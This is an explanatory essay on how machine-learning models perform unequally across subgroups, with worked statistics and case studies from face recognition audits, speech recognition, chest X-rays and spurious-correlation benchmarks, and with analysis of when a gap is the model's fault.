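Suppose a model is 95% accurate for 95% of its users and 55% accurate for the other 5%. Its average accuracy looks good at 93%, but it would fall to 75% if the two groups became equally common.

Average accuracy barely reflects the smaller group's performance because that group makes up only 5% of users. Raising its accuracy from 55% to 95% would add only two points to the average. A change that gains one point for the majority and loses 19 for the minority leaves the average unchanged, so a developer who compares models by average accuracy would see no difference. At 55% accuracy, the smaller group gets 32% of the errors.

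### How many test examples a group needs

Finding such a gap requires a separate score for each group, and small groups supply few test examples. For an accuracy of $a$ on $n$ independent examples, the usual 95% interval is

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a model is 80% accurate on a group, a test on 100 examples from that group gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either way. Hoeffding's looser bound gives 13.6 points. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way takes about 1,540 examples. The difference between two groups is noisier than either group's accuracy. With 100 examples from each group, its margin is about 11 points, so a measured gap of 10 points could be due to chance.

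Groups this small are common even in very large datasets. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assembled 12 datasets for studying subpopulation shift. In the four datasets below, each group combines an attribute, such as a demographic category, with a label.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (online comments) | 148,304 | 1,003 | 0.7% |
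| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 167,093 | 506 | 0.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 303,591 | 7,846 | 2.6% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 16,149 | 676 | 4.2% |

The CheXpert test set has 33,419 images. If each group's share is the same as in the training set, the smallest group has about 100 images and a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

The formula fails when a model makes no errors, because the interval then has zero width. A model with a true error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of getting 100 examples right, so a perfect score on 100 examples is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

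Testers also tend to underestimate worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, when they use the same sample to pick that group and to measure it. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate on each of 16 groups, and a tester has 100 examples from each. The lowest of the 16 measured scores will average about 73%, even though the model is equally accurate on every group. The tester can avoid this bias by picking the worst group with one sample and measuring it with a fresh one.

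### Gender classification from photographs

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. The tests took place in April and May 2017. Existing test sets were a poor basis for comparing groups. For example, only 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, were darker-skinned women.

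Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers classed the three lightest types as lighter and the three darkest as darker. They then divided people by skin group and gender into four groups. The smallest, darker-skinned women, had about 270 people.

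| Error rate, 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but they seem to be the share of each group that the product mislabelled. Weighted by group size, the four rates average 6.3% for Microsoft and 12.1% for IBM, which match the overall error rates. The averages have to match if the rates are shares of people mislabelled, but generally wouldn't if the rates were based on positive predictive values.

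Splitting the results by sex alone or skin type alone would have understated the gap. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, roughly half its rate for darker-skinned women. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, so darker skin did not raise its error rate for everyone.

The group error rates can also be used to estimate how much a test set's composition affects the average. If each group's error rate stayed the same on IJB-A, where 59.4% of people are lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's overall error would be about 2.2%, compared with 6.3% on the official portraits. IBM's would be about 5.1%, compared with 12.1%. The real figures could well be higher, because IJB-A has more varied poses and lighting than the portraits.

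Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether image quality explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They repeated the analysis on only the 437 South Africans, whose portraits had consistent lighting and resolution comparable to the European ones. Error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, close to those in the full set. Microsoft and Face++ made no errors on lighter-skinned women, but this subset had only about 27 of them, so zero errors would be consistent with a true error rate of 10%, though that uncertainty is too small to explain the gap.

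*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Overall error also fell, and about 4 points of Microsoft's 5.7-point improvement came from fewer errors on darker-skinned women.

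Two companies that the first audit had not covered did much worse. Amazon's product had an overall error rate of 8.7% and mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women. For Kairos, a smaller company, the figures were 6.6% and 22.5%. This suggests that public criticism prompted the improvement at the other three, although other explanations are hard to rule out with five companies.

The second audit used the same 1,270 people as the first, so a new set of faces would have been a stronger test of whether the improvement carries over to other people. Buolamwini and Gebru had not released their photographs, but anyone could have collected similar ones from the parliaments' websites. There is now little left to test in two of the products. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, IBM no longer makes face analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it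 would retire gender classification in 2023.

### False matches in face recognition

To determine whether two photographs show the same person, face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, computes a similarity score for the pair, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match occurs when the software matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

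The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In 2019, it published a study that used 18.27 million photographs of about 8.5 million people. NIST reported that false match rates differed between groups much more than false non-match rates did in many of the algorithms, but not all.

NIST still measures these gaps and reports them on its *FRTE Demographics* page, with tables last updated in March 2025. Each algorithm has a single threshold that gives a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 overall. NIST computes the rate separately for 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each comparison pairs two people from the same group, which is a harder test than pairing strangers at random. The photographs are high-quality portraits, so blur and bad lighting can't explain much of the variation between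 groups.

*Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026), gives false match rates for one algorithm from March 2023, all at the same threshold. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. Grother chose these groups to show how widely the rates can vary, so the ratio compares extremes within one algorithm and is not typical of any two groups.

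Differences in false match rates become more serious when software searches a database, because every search involves many comparisons. If the false match rate is FMR and the database holds $N$ people, none of whom is the person in the photograph, the chance of at least one false match is

$$\text{FPIR} = 1-(1-\text{FMR})^N \approx N\times\text{FMR}$$

FPIR stands for false positive identification rate, and the approximation holds when $N\times\text{FMR}$ is small. Grother describes a casino with a database of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false matches.

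With several groups, the result also depends on who is in the database. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from a second. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the first group, 1 in 10 million within the second and zero between them. A search for someone from the first group produces 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2 false matches on average, and a search for someone from the second produces 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008. A thousand searches from each group therefore produce about 200 false matches in the first and 8 in the second. The algorithm's rates differ by a factor of 100, but the outcomes differ by a factor of 25, because the second group has four times as many people in the database. (Some search algorithms don't work by separate comparisons, and for those the formula does not apply.)

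The groups with the worst results differ between algorithms. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, whereas the 2019 study reported higher rates for East Asians in general. According to a summary of that study on Explore AI Ethics (2019), some developers submitted highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. So large gaps are not inevitable, though Grother reports that false match rates still depend on demographics for most algorithms submitted to the ongoing test.

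### Face searches by police and shops

British police run an estimated 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, comparing faces from sources such as CCTV and doorbell cameras with more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the facial recognition software, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives its false positive identification rates.

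| Person in the search photograph | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The 5.5% rate for Black people is itself an average over men and women, and it is far from the rate for either sex. It is consistent with a test in which a little over half of the Black subjects were women. A police force that knew only this average would overestimate the risk to Black men by a factor of about 14 and underestimate the risk to Black women by almost half.

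These rates apply at a lower setting of the tool, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and the laboratory found the problem only in limited circumstances. But the setting was partly a choice. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only shortly before December 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

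The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. How reassuring this is depends on the number of searches in the test. If the actual false positive rates were 0.04% for one group and 0.4% for another, a test with 500 searches per group would produce 0.2 and 2 false positives on average, so it would probably miss the tenfold gap. With 50,000 searches per group, the averages would be 20 and 200, and the gap would be obvious.

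US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. They noted higher false positive rates in shops that mainly served Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. A comparison between shops is weaker evidence about the algorithm than a laboratory test, because the cameras and the people in the database can also differ. The Federation also counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US tied to face recognition errors as of March 2026. This count can't be converted into error rates without the number of searches for each group.

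### Speech recognition and dialect

For speech systems, the measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

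The recordings total almost 20 hours, but sentences from one speaker are not independent tests, so the uncertainty depends more on the number of speakers (115) than on the number of words. Even so, a 16-point gap across five systems is hard to attribute to an unlucky choice of speakers. Part of the gap could have come from what people said rather than how they said it, so Koenecke and colleagues also compared identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers, and found a gap about as large. The result applies to the systems of the time and can't be used to estimate the gap in current ones.

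Researchers can make the same kind of matched comparison with large language models by writing each question in two dialects. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *One Language, Many Gaps*, had speakers of African American Vernacular English rewrite more than 1,200 questions from existing tests of reasoning and programming. Almost all the models they tested did worse on the rewritten questions. Both versions of each question have the same answer, so harder tasks can't explain the gap.

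Matching also reduces sampling noise. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,200 standard questions correctly and 75% of their dialect versions. If the two sets of questions were unrelated, the margin of error on the 5-point gap would be 3.3 points. But if the questions are matched, and the model gets only the standard version right in 100 pairs and only the dialect version right in 40, the other 1,060 pairs contribute nothing to the gap, and the margin falls to 1.9 points.

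The study measures how dialect affects performance on the same task. Real users who speak different dialects may also ask about different things, and matched questions would not capture the part of a subgroup gap that results from this. The tested models are several generations old, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current models.

### Chest X-rays

In medicine, the direction of an error can matter more than the overall error rate. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined how often models label ill patients as having no finding, an error that could delay treatment. Across several large X-ray datasets, the models made this error more often for under-served groups, and even more often for patients in two such groups, such as Hispanic women.

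A hospital could try to remove the gap by adjusting the model until its error rates match across groups. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the adjustment lasts when the model moves to another hospital, using six chest X-ray datasets from different countries as well as images of skin and eyes. Adjusting a model reduced the gap on data like its training data, but the models that best balanced accuracy and fairness on that data were often not the best on data from elsewhere.

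A performance gap between groups can appear at a new hospital even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model misses 10% of disease on standard scans and 30% on portable ones, regardless of the patient's group. At hospital A, 20% of each group's scans are portable, so the model misses 14% of disease in both groups. At hospital B, 10% of the first group's scans are portable and 50% of the second group's are, so the model misses 12% of disease in the first group and 20% in the second. A check at hospital A would correctly find no gap, but it wouldn't predict the gap at hospital B.

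Yang and colleagues found that the models whose internal features revealed less about a patient's demographic group were often the fairest at new sites. This pattern is more useful to a developer than a fairness score from the original hospital alone, but it is only a tendency across models, so developers still need to test at the new site.

### Toxic comments and satellite images

Two tasks in the WILDS benchmark also have large drops in accuracy, but the two drops measure different things.

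| Task | Higher figure | Lower figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 92.2%, average over all comments | 56.0%, worst group | 36.2 points |
| Satellite images | 48.6%, worst region, with training data from the test period | 32.3%, worst region, without it | 16.3 points |

In the first task, a model classifies online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Koh and colleagues group the comments by whether they mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black, and score the model separately on toxic and non-toxic comments within each group. They evaluate the model by its lowest score. The 36.2-point difference between the average and the worst group is a subgroup gap because both figures come from the same model and test set.

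The groups are defined by whom a comment mentions, not by who wrote it. The gap also depends partly on whether the comments are toxic. If 10% of comments are toxic, a filter that approves everything is 90% accurate on average but 0% accurate on toxic comments, whoever they mention. Comparing toxic comments that mention one identity with other toxic comments would separate the effect of the identity from the difficulty of detecting toxicity.

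In the satellite task, a model sorts images into 62 kinds of building or land use. Its training images date from before 2013 and its test images from 2016 or later. The two figures for this task both give accuracy in the worst region, but they come from models with different training data. The 16.3-point difference therefore estimates how much accuracy in that region is lost to the passage of time, not the gap between regions.

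Koh and colleagues also report that a model trained without data from the test period was 55.3% accurate on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa, a gap of 22.5 points. The training data have far fewer images from Africa. With training data from the test period, accuracy in the worst region was still only 48.6%, so newer images alone would not have made the model accurate there.

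Distribution shift does not always lower accuracy much, and Koh and colleagues left out the datasets where accuracy held up. Besides the driving images and product reviews mentioned earlier, these include a dataset of police stops, used to predict whether a person is illegally carrying a weapon, with shifts across race and location. Another contains Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, with shifts to new users and later years.

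A model can be less accurate for one group than for another even when the shift between them causes no loss of accuracy. Suppose a model is 70% accurate for the first group and 60% accurate for the second, whether it trains on the first group, the second or both. The shift then doesn't reduce accuracy, but the second group still gets a third more errors.

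## What causes a subgroup gap, and when it is the model's fault

A model that is less accurate for one group than for another may already be as good as any model could be for both. Many people would still blame the model, by an argument with two premises:

1. The model is less accurate for one group than for the other.
2. A good model would be equally accurate for both.

A large enough test can show that the accuracies differ. The assumption about good models is usually false.

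### The best possible model can have a gap

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, asked how a Bayes-optimal predictor would perform on groups whose data differ. They considered a group-blind version, which receives only the inputs $X$, and a group-aware version, which also receives the group $A$. They reused the names of distribution shifts for differences between groups:

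| Case | Differs between groups | Same in every group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | One group is older, but people of the same age have the same risk |
| Outcome shift | $P(Y\mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | An unrecorded exposure raises one group's risk at every age |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ | A disease is more common in one group but looks the same |
| Presentation shift | $P(X\mid Y)$ | $P(Y)$ | A disease is equally common but causes different symptoms |

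In none of these cases does Bayes-optimality guarantee equal average performance, even with unlimited data that represent every group well.

The label-shift settings from their simulations make a good worked example. A measurement averages 1 in ill people and −1 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Half of group A is ill, and a tenth of group B. The log-odds of illness for someone with measurement $x$, in a group with prevalence $\pi$, are

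$$2x + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The best group-aware model flags anyone whose risk is at least 50%, which means a measurement above 0 in group A and above 1.10 in group B. If the groups are the same size, the best group-blind model must use the overall prevalence of 30%, which gives a threshold of 0.42 for everyone.

| | Group A (50% ill) | Group B (10% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware: sensitivity | 84.1% | 46.1% |
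| Group-aware: specificity | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| Group-aware: accuracy | 84.1% | 93.0% |
| Group-blind: sensitivity | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Group-blind: specificity | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Group-blind: accuracy | 82.0% | 90.2% |

No other rule that uses this measurement makes fewer errors in either group than the group-aware model. Even so, an auditor would conclude that the model is unfair to group A if they compared accuracies, and to group B if they compared sensitivities.

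The group-blind model satisfies equalised odds, a popular fairness criterion that requires equal sensitivity and specificity across groups. It is also less accurate for both groups, and the same score corresponds to a different risk in each. Someone with a score of 50% has a 70% chance of being ill in group A and a 21% chance in group B.

### Comparing like with like

To check whether a known difference between groups explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. They choose a control variable $V$, such as the inputs or the label, and weight each person by the probability that someone with the same $V$ belongs to the group. If $m$ is the measure of performance for one person, the remaining difference is

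$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[m\mid A=a]-\frac{\mathbb{E}[w(V)\,m]}{\mathbb{E}[w(V)]},\qquad w(V)=P(A=a\mid V)$$

Because the weights are probabilities, they can't become huge, unlike the importance weights described earlier.

In the example, the group-blind model is 86.1% accurate overall and 82.0% accurate in group A. With the label as the control variable, each ill person has a weight of 5/6 and each healthy person a weight of 5/14. Half of the weighted population is then ill, as in group A, and weighted accuracy is 82.0%. $T_a$ is therefore zero, so the difference in prevalence explains the whole 4.1-point gap.

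Which variable to control for depends on the type of shift and the model. Controlling for the inputs explains the gap under covariate shift, and controlling for the label explains it under label shift if the model is group-blind. For a group-aware Bayes-optimal model, controlling for the model's score works in every case. This means checking whether people with the same score are equally likely to be ill, whatever their group.

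Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on Californian census records. When the model predicted whether someone earned over \$50,000, differences in the inputs explained much of the variation between racial and ethnic groups. They generally didn't explain the variation when the model predicted enrolment in public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved those predictions for nearly every group.

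A $T_a$ of zero doesn't show that a model is good. Under covariate shift, even a poor group-blind model gets zero when the inputs are the control variable, because it makes the same prediction for people with the same inputs. If the model fits badly where most of one group's inputs lie, the method attributes that group's extra errors to the inputs, although a better model might have avoided them.

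### People missing from the data

Selection bias can make a model look equally good for two groups when it is worse for one of them. Suppose 20% of people in each group are ill. A clinic's records include 80% of healthy people from both groups, 50% of ill people from group A and 25% of ill people from group B. These selection rates come from one of Pfohl's simulations. In the records, 13.5% of group A and 7.2% of group B are ill. A model that predicts these risks is perfectly calibrated for both groups on any test set from the same records. In the population, it underestimates the risk by 6.5 percentage points for group A and 12.8 for group B.

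The choice of who gets scanned can also create a gap in the test set. Suppose a model errs on 5% of clear scans and 40% of ambiguous ones in both groups, and 30% of people in each group would have an ambiguous scan. If everyone were scanned, the error rate would be 15.5% for both groups. But if doctors scan people in group B mostly when they are unsure of the diagnosis, 50% of that group's scans in the test set might be ambiguous, against 10% of group A's. The measured error rates would then be 22.5% for group B and 8.5% for group A.

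Controlling for scan clarity would show that this second gap comes from who got a scan. The missing ill patients are harder to detect because they are also missing from the test set. A developer can find them only by knowing how people came to be in the records or by following up a random sample of people who aren't in them.

### Too few examples

Other gaps do come from faults that a developer can correct. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the Bayes-optimal predictor makes. Bias is the error from a type of model that can't fit the group well, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance is the error that changes from one random training set to another. The gap between two groups is

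$$\big|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\big|$$

(With the 0–1 loss, some contributions can be negative, because random variation sometimes corrects a wrong answer.)

A group with few training examples usually has high variance. As the number of its examples $n$ grows, its error tends to follow $\alpha n^{-\beta}+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error that more data cannot remove. Suppose the error for each of two groups is $0.10 + 1/\sqrt{n}$, and the training set has 10,000 examples from one group and 100 from the other. Their error rates are then 11% and 20%. With 2,500 examples, the smaller group's error would fall to 12%.

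Now suppose the second group also has 10,000 examples but a floor of 19%. The gap is again 9 points, and a million examples would reduce that group's error only to 19.1%. Developers can tell the two situations apart by retraining on random subsets of the data and plotting each group's error against $n$. More data of the same kind helps if the worse-off group's curve is still falling steeply.

Chen and colleagues found one subgroup gap that more data might eliminate and another that it would probably only narrow. A model predicting book review ratings had a mean squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, and their learning curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap. For a model predicting whether people earned over \$50,000, the gap in false negatives between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew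 from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extrapolated to unlimited data, the curves still showed gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives.

Part of the remaining difference may be noise. One method estimated the lowest possible error at between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. These estimates are rough because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, the Bayes-optimal predictor is usually unavailable. Chen and colleagues also looked for groups whose inputs might lack useful information. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, a much larger difference than in other occupations. They suggest that finer categories of managerial work could help.

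### Spurious correlations

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, the standard dataset for studying spurious correlations. Each image combines a photograph of a bird with a separate background of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are rare among the 4,795 training images.

In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), a model trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) had an accuracy of 98.1% on the training mix of groups, 88.1% with all four groups weighted equally, and 70.7% on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy varies between experiments, and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) gives about 60% for the minority groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with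 Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, so some of the model's errors may be correct answers.

The background is useful when the bird is hard to make out. But models also rely on it when the bird's shape is enough to determine the label. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) offers two explanations for this.

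They call one of them geometric skew. In an invented example, each bird has a shape score, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and a background score of +1 for water and −1 for land. A linear classifier multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Training finds the smallest weights that give every waterbird a total of at least 1 and every landbird a total of at most −1. Many birds appear on their usual background, so some of them are hard cases with shape scores of only ±0.2. The few birds on the other background all happen to have shape scores of at least 1 in magnitude.

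A classifier that ignores the background needs a shape weight of 5 to bring the hard cases up to a total of 1. Weights of 1.67 for shape and 0.67 for background also meet every requirement:

- a hard waterbird on water gets 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1
- a clear waterbird on land gets 1 × 1.67 − 0.67 = 1

This pair of weights, which uses the background, has a size (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of 1.8 instead of 5, so training selects it. A hard waterbird on land then scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, and the classifier labels it a landbird.

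More generally, a larger set of images contains more hard cases, so classifying it takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority images by shape alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. For simple tasks of this kind, they prove that the background's weight is at least $1-2\sqrt{r}$ and at most $1/r-1$. If $r$ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, and if $r$ is 0.9, it is at most about 0.11.

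Their other explanation, statistical skew, applies even when there are no hard cases. Suppose every shape score is +1 or −1 and the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. The first steps of gradient descent then add about 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 to the background's weight for every 1 they add to the shape's weight. Later steps could undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls, so the correction takes exponentially long.

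To isolate statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with an added marker that matched the label and one with a marker that contradicted it. They trained some networks on this balanced set and others on a set in which they repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the contradicting ones 10 to 1. Repeating images adds no hard cases, so both sets had the same geometry. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the marker, for both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

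Small groups can have high error for either reason, since the minority groups in Waterbirds also have few examples. A developer can tell the two causes apart by pasting the same bird onto the other background. If the prediction changes, the model is using the background. Adding more images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water would reduce both the statistical and the geometric skew. Adding more images with the same mix would not change the statistical skew and might not reduce the geometric skew much.

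A spurious correlation between the label and one attribute can cause a performance gap across a different attribute. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), where this happened, corrections based on the groups with the gap didn't remove it, but corrections based on some other groupings reduced it by up to a factor of ten.

### Subclasses that nobody labelled

A single label can cover several different conditions. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

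About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, for whom pneumothorax can be fatal. The correlation between drains and pneumothorax is spurious, and nobody could see its effect until someone labelled the drains.

Hidden subclasses can also be rare or subtle without any misleading feature. A model for hip fractures detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 91.1% of one uncommon type and 90.0% of subtle ones. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% figure is imprecise. More data of the same kind could plausibly help with rare fractures. It would help less with untreated pneumothorax if four in five of the new cases also had chest drains.

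Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to look for subclasses. Experts can list and label them in advance, but may leave some out. An auditor can look for patterns among a model's errors, but may miss rare ones. An algorithm can group images that the model represents similarly. On the pneumothorax cases, a simple clustering method found a high-error cluster in which 17% of images had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate the subclasses the researchers already knew.

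In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across subgroups that an algorithm had discovered. It varied more across these subgroups than across those defined by recorded patient data. In one discovered subgroup, the model for detecting enlarged hearts had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 1.7%, so it flagged almost everyone. Searching many subgroups for the worst one exaggerates the gap unless the developer measures it again on fresh data.

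Hidden subclasses may also explain a gap between demographic groups. A mammography study, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, accounted for the overlap between race, age, breast density and type of abnormality. It found that architectural distortion, a subtle change in the pattern of breast tissue, was significantly associated with false negatives, but race was not. A developer can check for this by comparing the groups within each subclass. If the gap disappears, the groups differ in how common the subclasses are, and improving the model on the difficult subclass would help everyone who has it.

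### Models that tie on the test set but differ on a group

Training the same network twice can produce two models with the same test score but different subgroup gaps. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In its medical imaging experiments, models that differed only in their random seed, which sets choices such as the starting weights, varied in performance across camera types and skin types, though the skin-type result was exploratory. The overall test score doesn't reveal such differences because a small group barely affects the average.

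Retraining with several seeds helps to identify this cause. A strong spurious correlation tends to produce a similar gap every time, because using the spurious feature helps the model fit the training data. If the gap changes size or direction from seed to seed, the training data only partly determine how the model behaves on that group. A shortage of examples can produce similar variation, but that variation should shrink as the group's share of the data grows. More data of the same kind helps little if it includes almost no examples from the group, as with a new type of camera. A labelled test set from the group would at least let the developer choose the seed that works best for that group.

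### Worse inputs or labels for one group

Sometimes the data are less accurate for one group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a model that classified bone and joint X-rays as normal or abnormal. A radiologist who reviewed the labels found that they marked 92% of fractures as abnormal but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. The model's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative disease. A lack of examples probably doesn't explain the gap, because degenerative disease was the most common of the three subclasses reviewed. Poor labels may not be the only cause, since the disease is also harder to see. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which would make the labels for those findings less accurate. They doubt that this gap matters to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding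 and rarely leads to rapid complications.

Bad labels can also hide a gap. If the labels miss 40% of the disease cases in one group, in both the training and test sets, a model that reproduces the labels perfectly gets a perfect score. More data labeled the same way won't help, but having experts relabel a random sample from each group would reveal the problem.

Noise in the inputs can cause a gap even when it is the same for everyone, as *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows. Suppose a model estimates people's true blood values from noisy readings. The true value averages 100 in a group with 90% of the population and 120 in a group with the other 10%, so the overall average is 102. If half of the variation in the readings is measurement error, the best linear estimate that ignores group membership is halfway between a person's reading and 102. It averages 101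 for the majority, which is 1 too high, and 111 for the minority, which is 9 too low.

Unlimited data would not close this gap, so it would still be there when the learning curve leveled off. A more accurate measurement would reduce the gap for both groups. Giving the model each person's group as an input would remove the average error but not the noise in individual estimates.

### Unequal error as a harm in itself

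Some people object that the cause of a gap makes no difference to the people it harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) holds that unequal performance matters because it leads to unequal outcomes. On this view, a group whose illnesses are missed more often is worse off even if no model could have done better with the same inputs. Chen and colleagues also treat differences in error as discriminatory throughout their analysis, although they acknowledge that such differences may not be discriminatory in some fields.

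In the label-shift example, the best group-aware model detects 84% of ill people in group A and 46% in group B. A developer could lower the threshold for group B until the two rates match. Among 1,000 people in group B, 100 of whom are ill, the model would then detect 84 cases instead of 46, but false alarms would rise from 16 to 143.

That may well be worth it, because the 0–1 loss counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule flags anyone whose risk is at least 10%. Sensitivity is then 84% in group B and 98% in group A. So a realistic weighting of the two errors reduces the harm to group B, but a 14-point gap remains, and people who object to unequal error as such would still want the developer to reduce it.

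Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error for both without extra information or added bias or variance. Anyone who requires equal error must therefore have the developer measure something new, accept worse predictions for at least one group, or not use the model. They must also choose which kind of error should be equal, because when prevalence differs between groups and predictions are imperfect, a model can't be calibrated in every group and also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

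Someone who objects only to avoidable error would ask the developer to show that the data represent each group, that the labels are sound, and that neither more data nor a better model would improve predictions for the worse-off group. A gap may remain even then. I think this is the better test of whether the model is at fault, but it is easy to abuse. Nobody can observe the lowest possible error directly, so a developer could call any persistent gap irreducible. Even if a gap is irreducible with the inputs the developer chose to collect, other inputs might reduce it.

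## Training for the worst-off group

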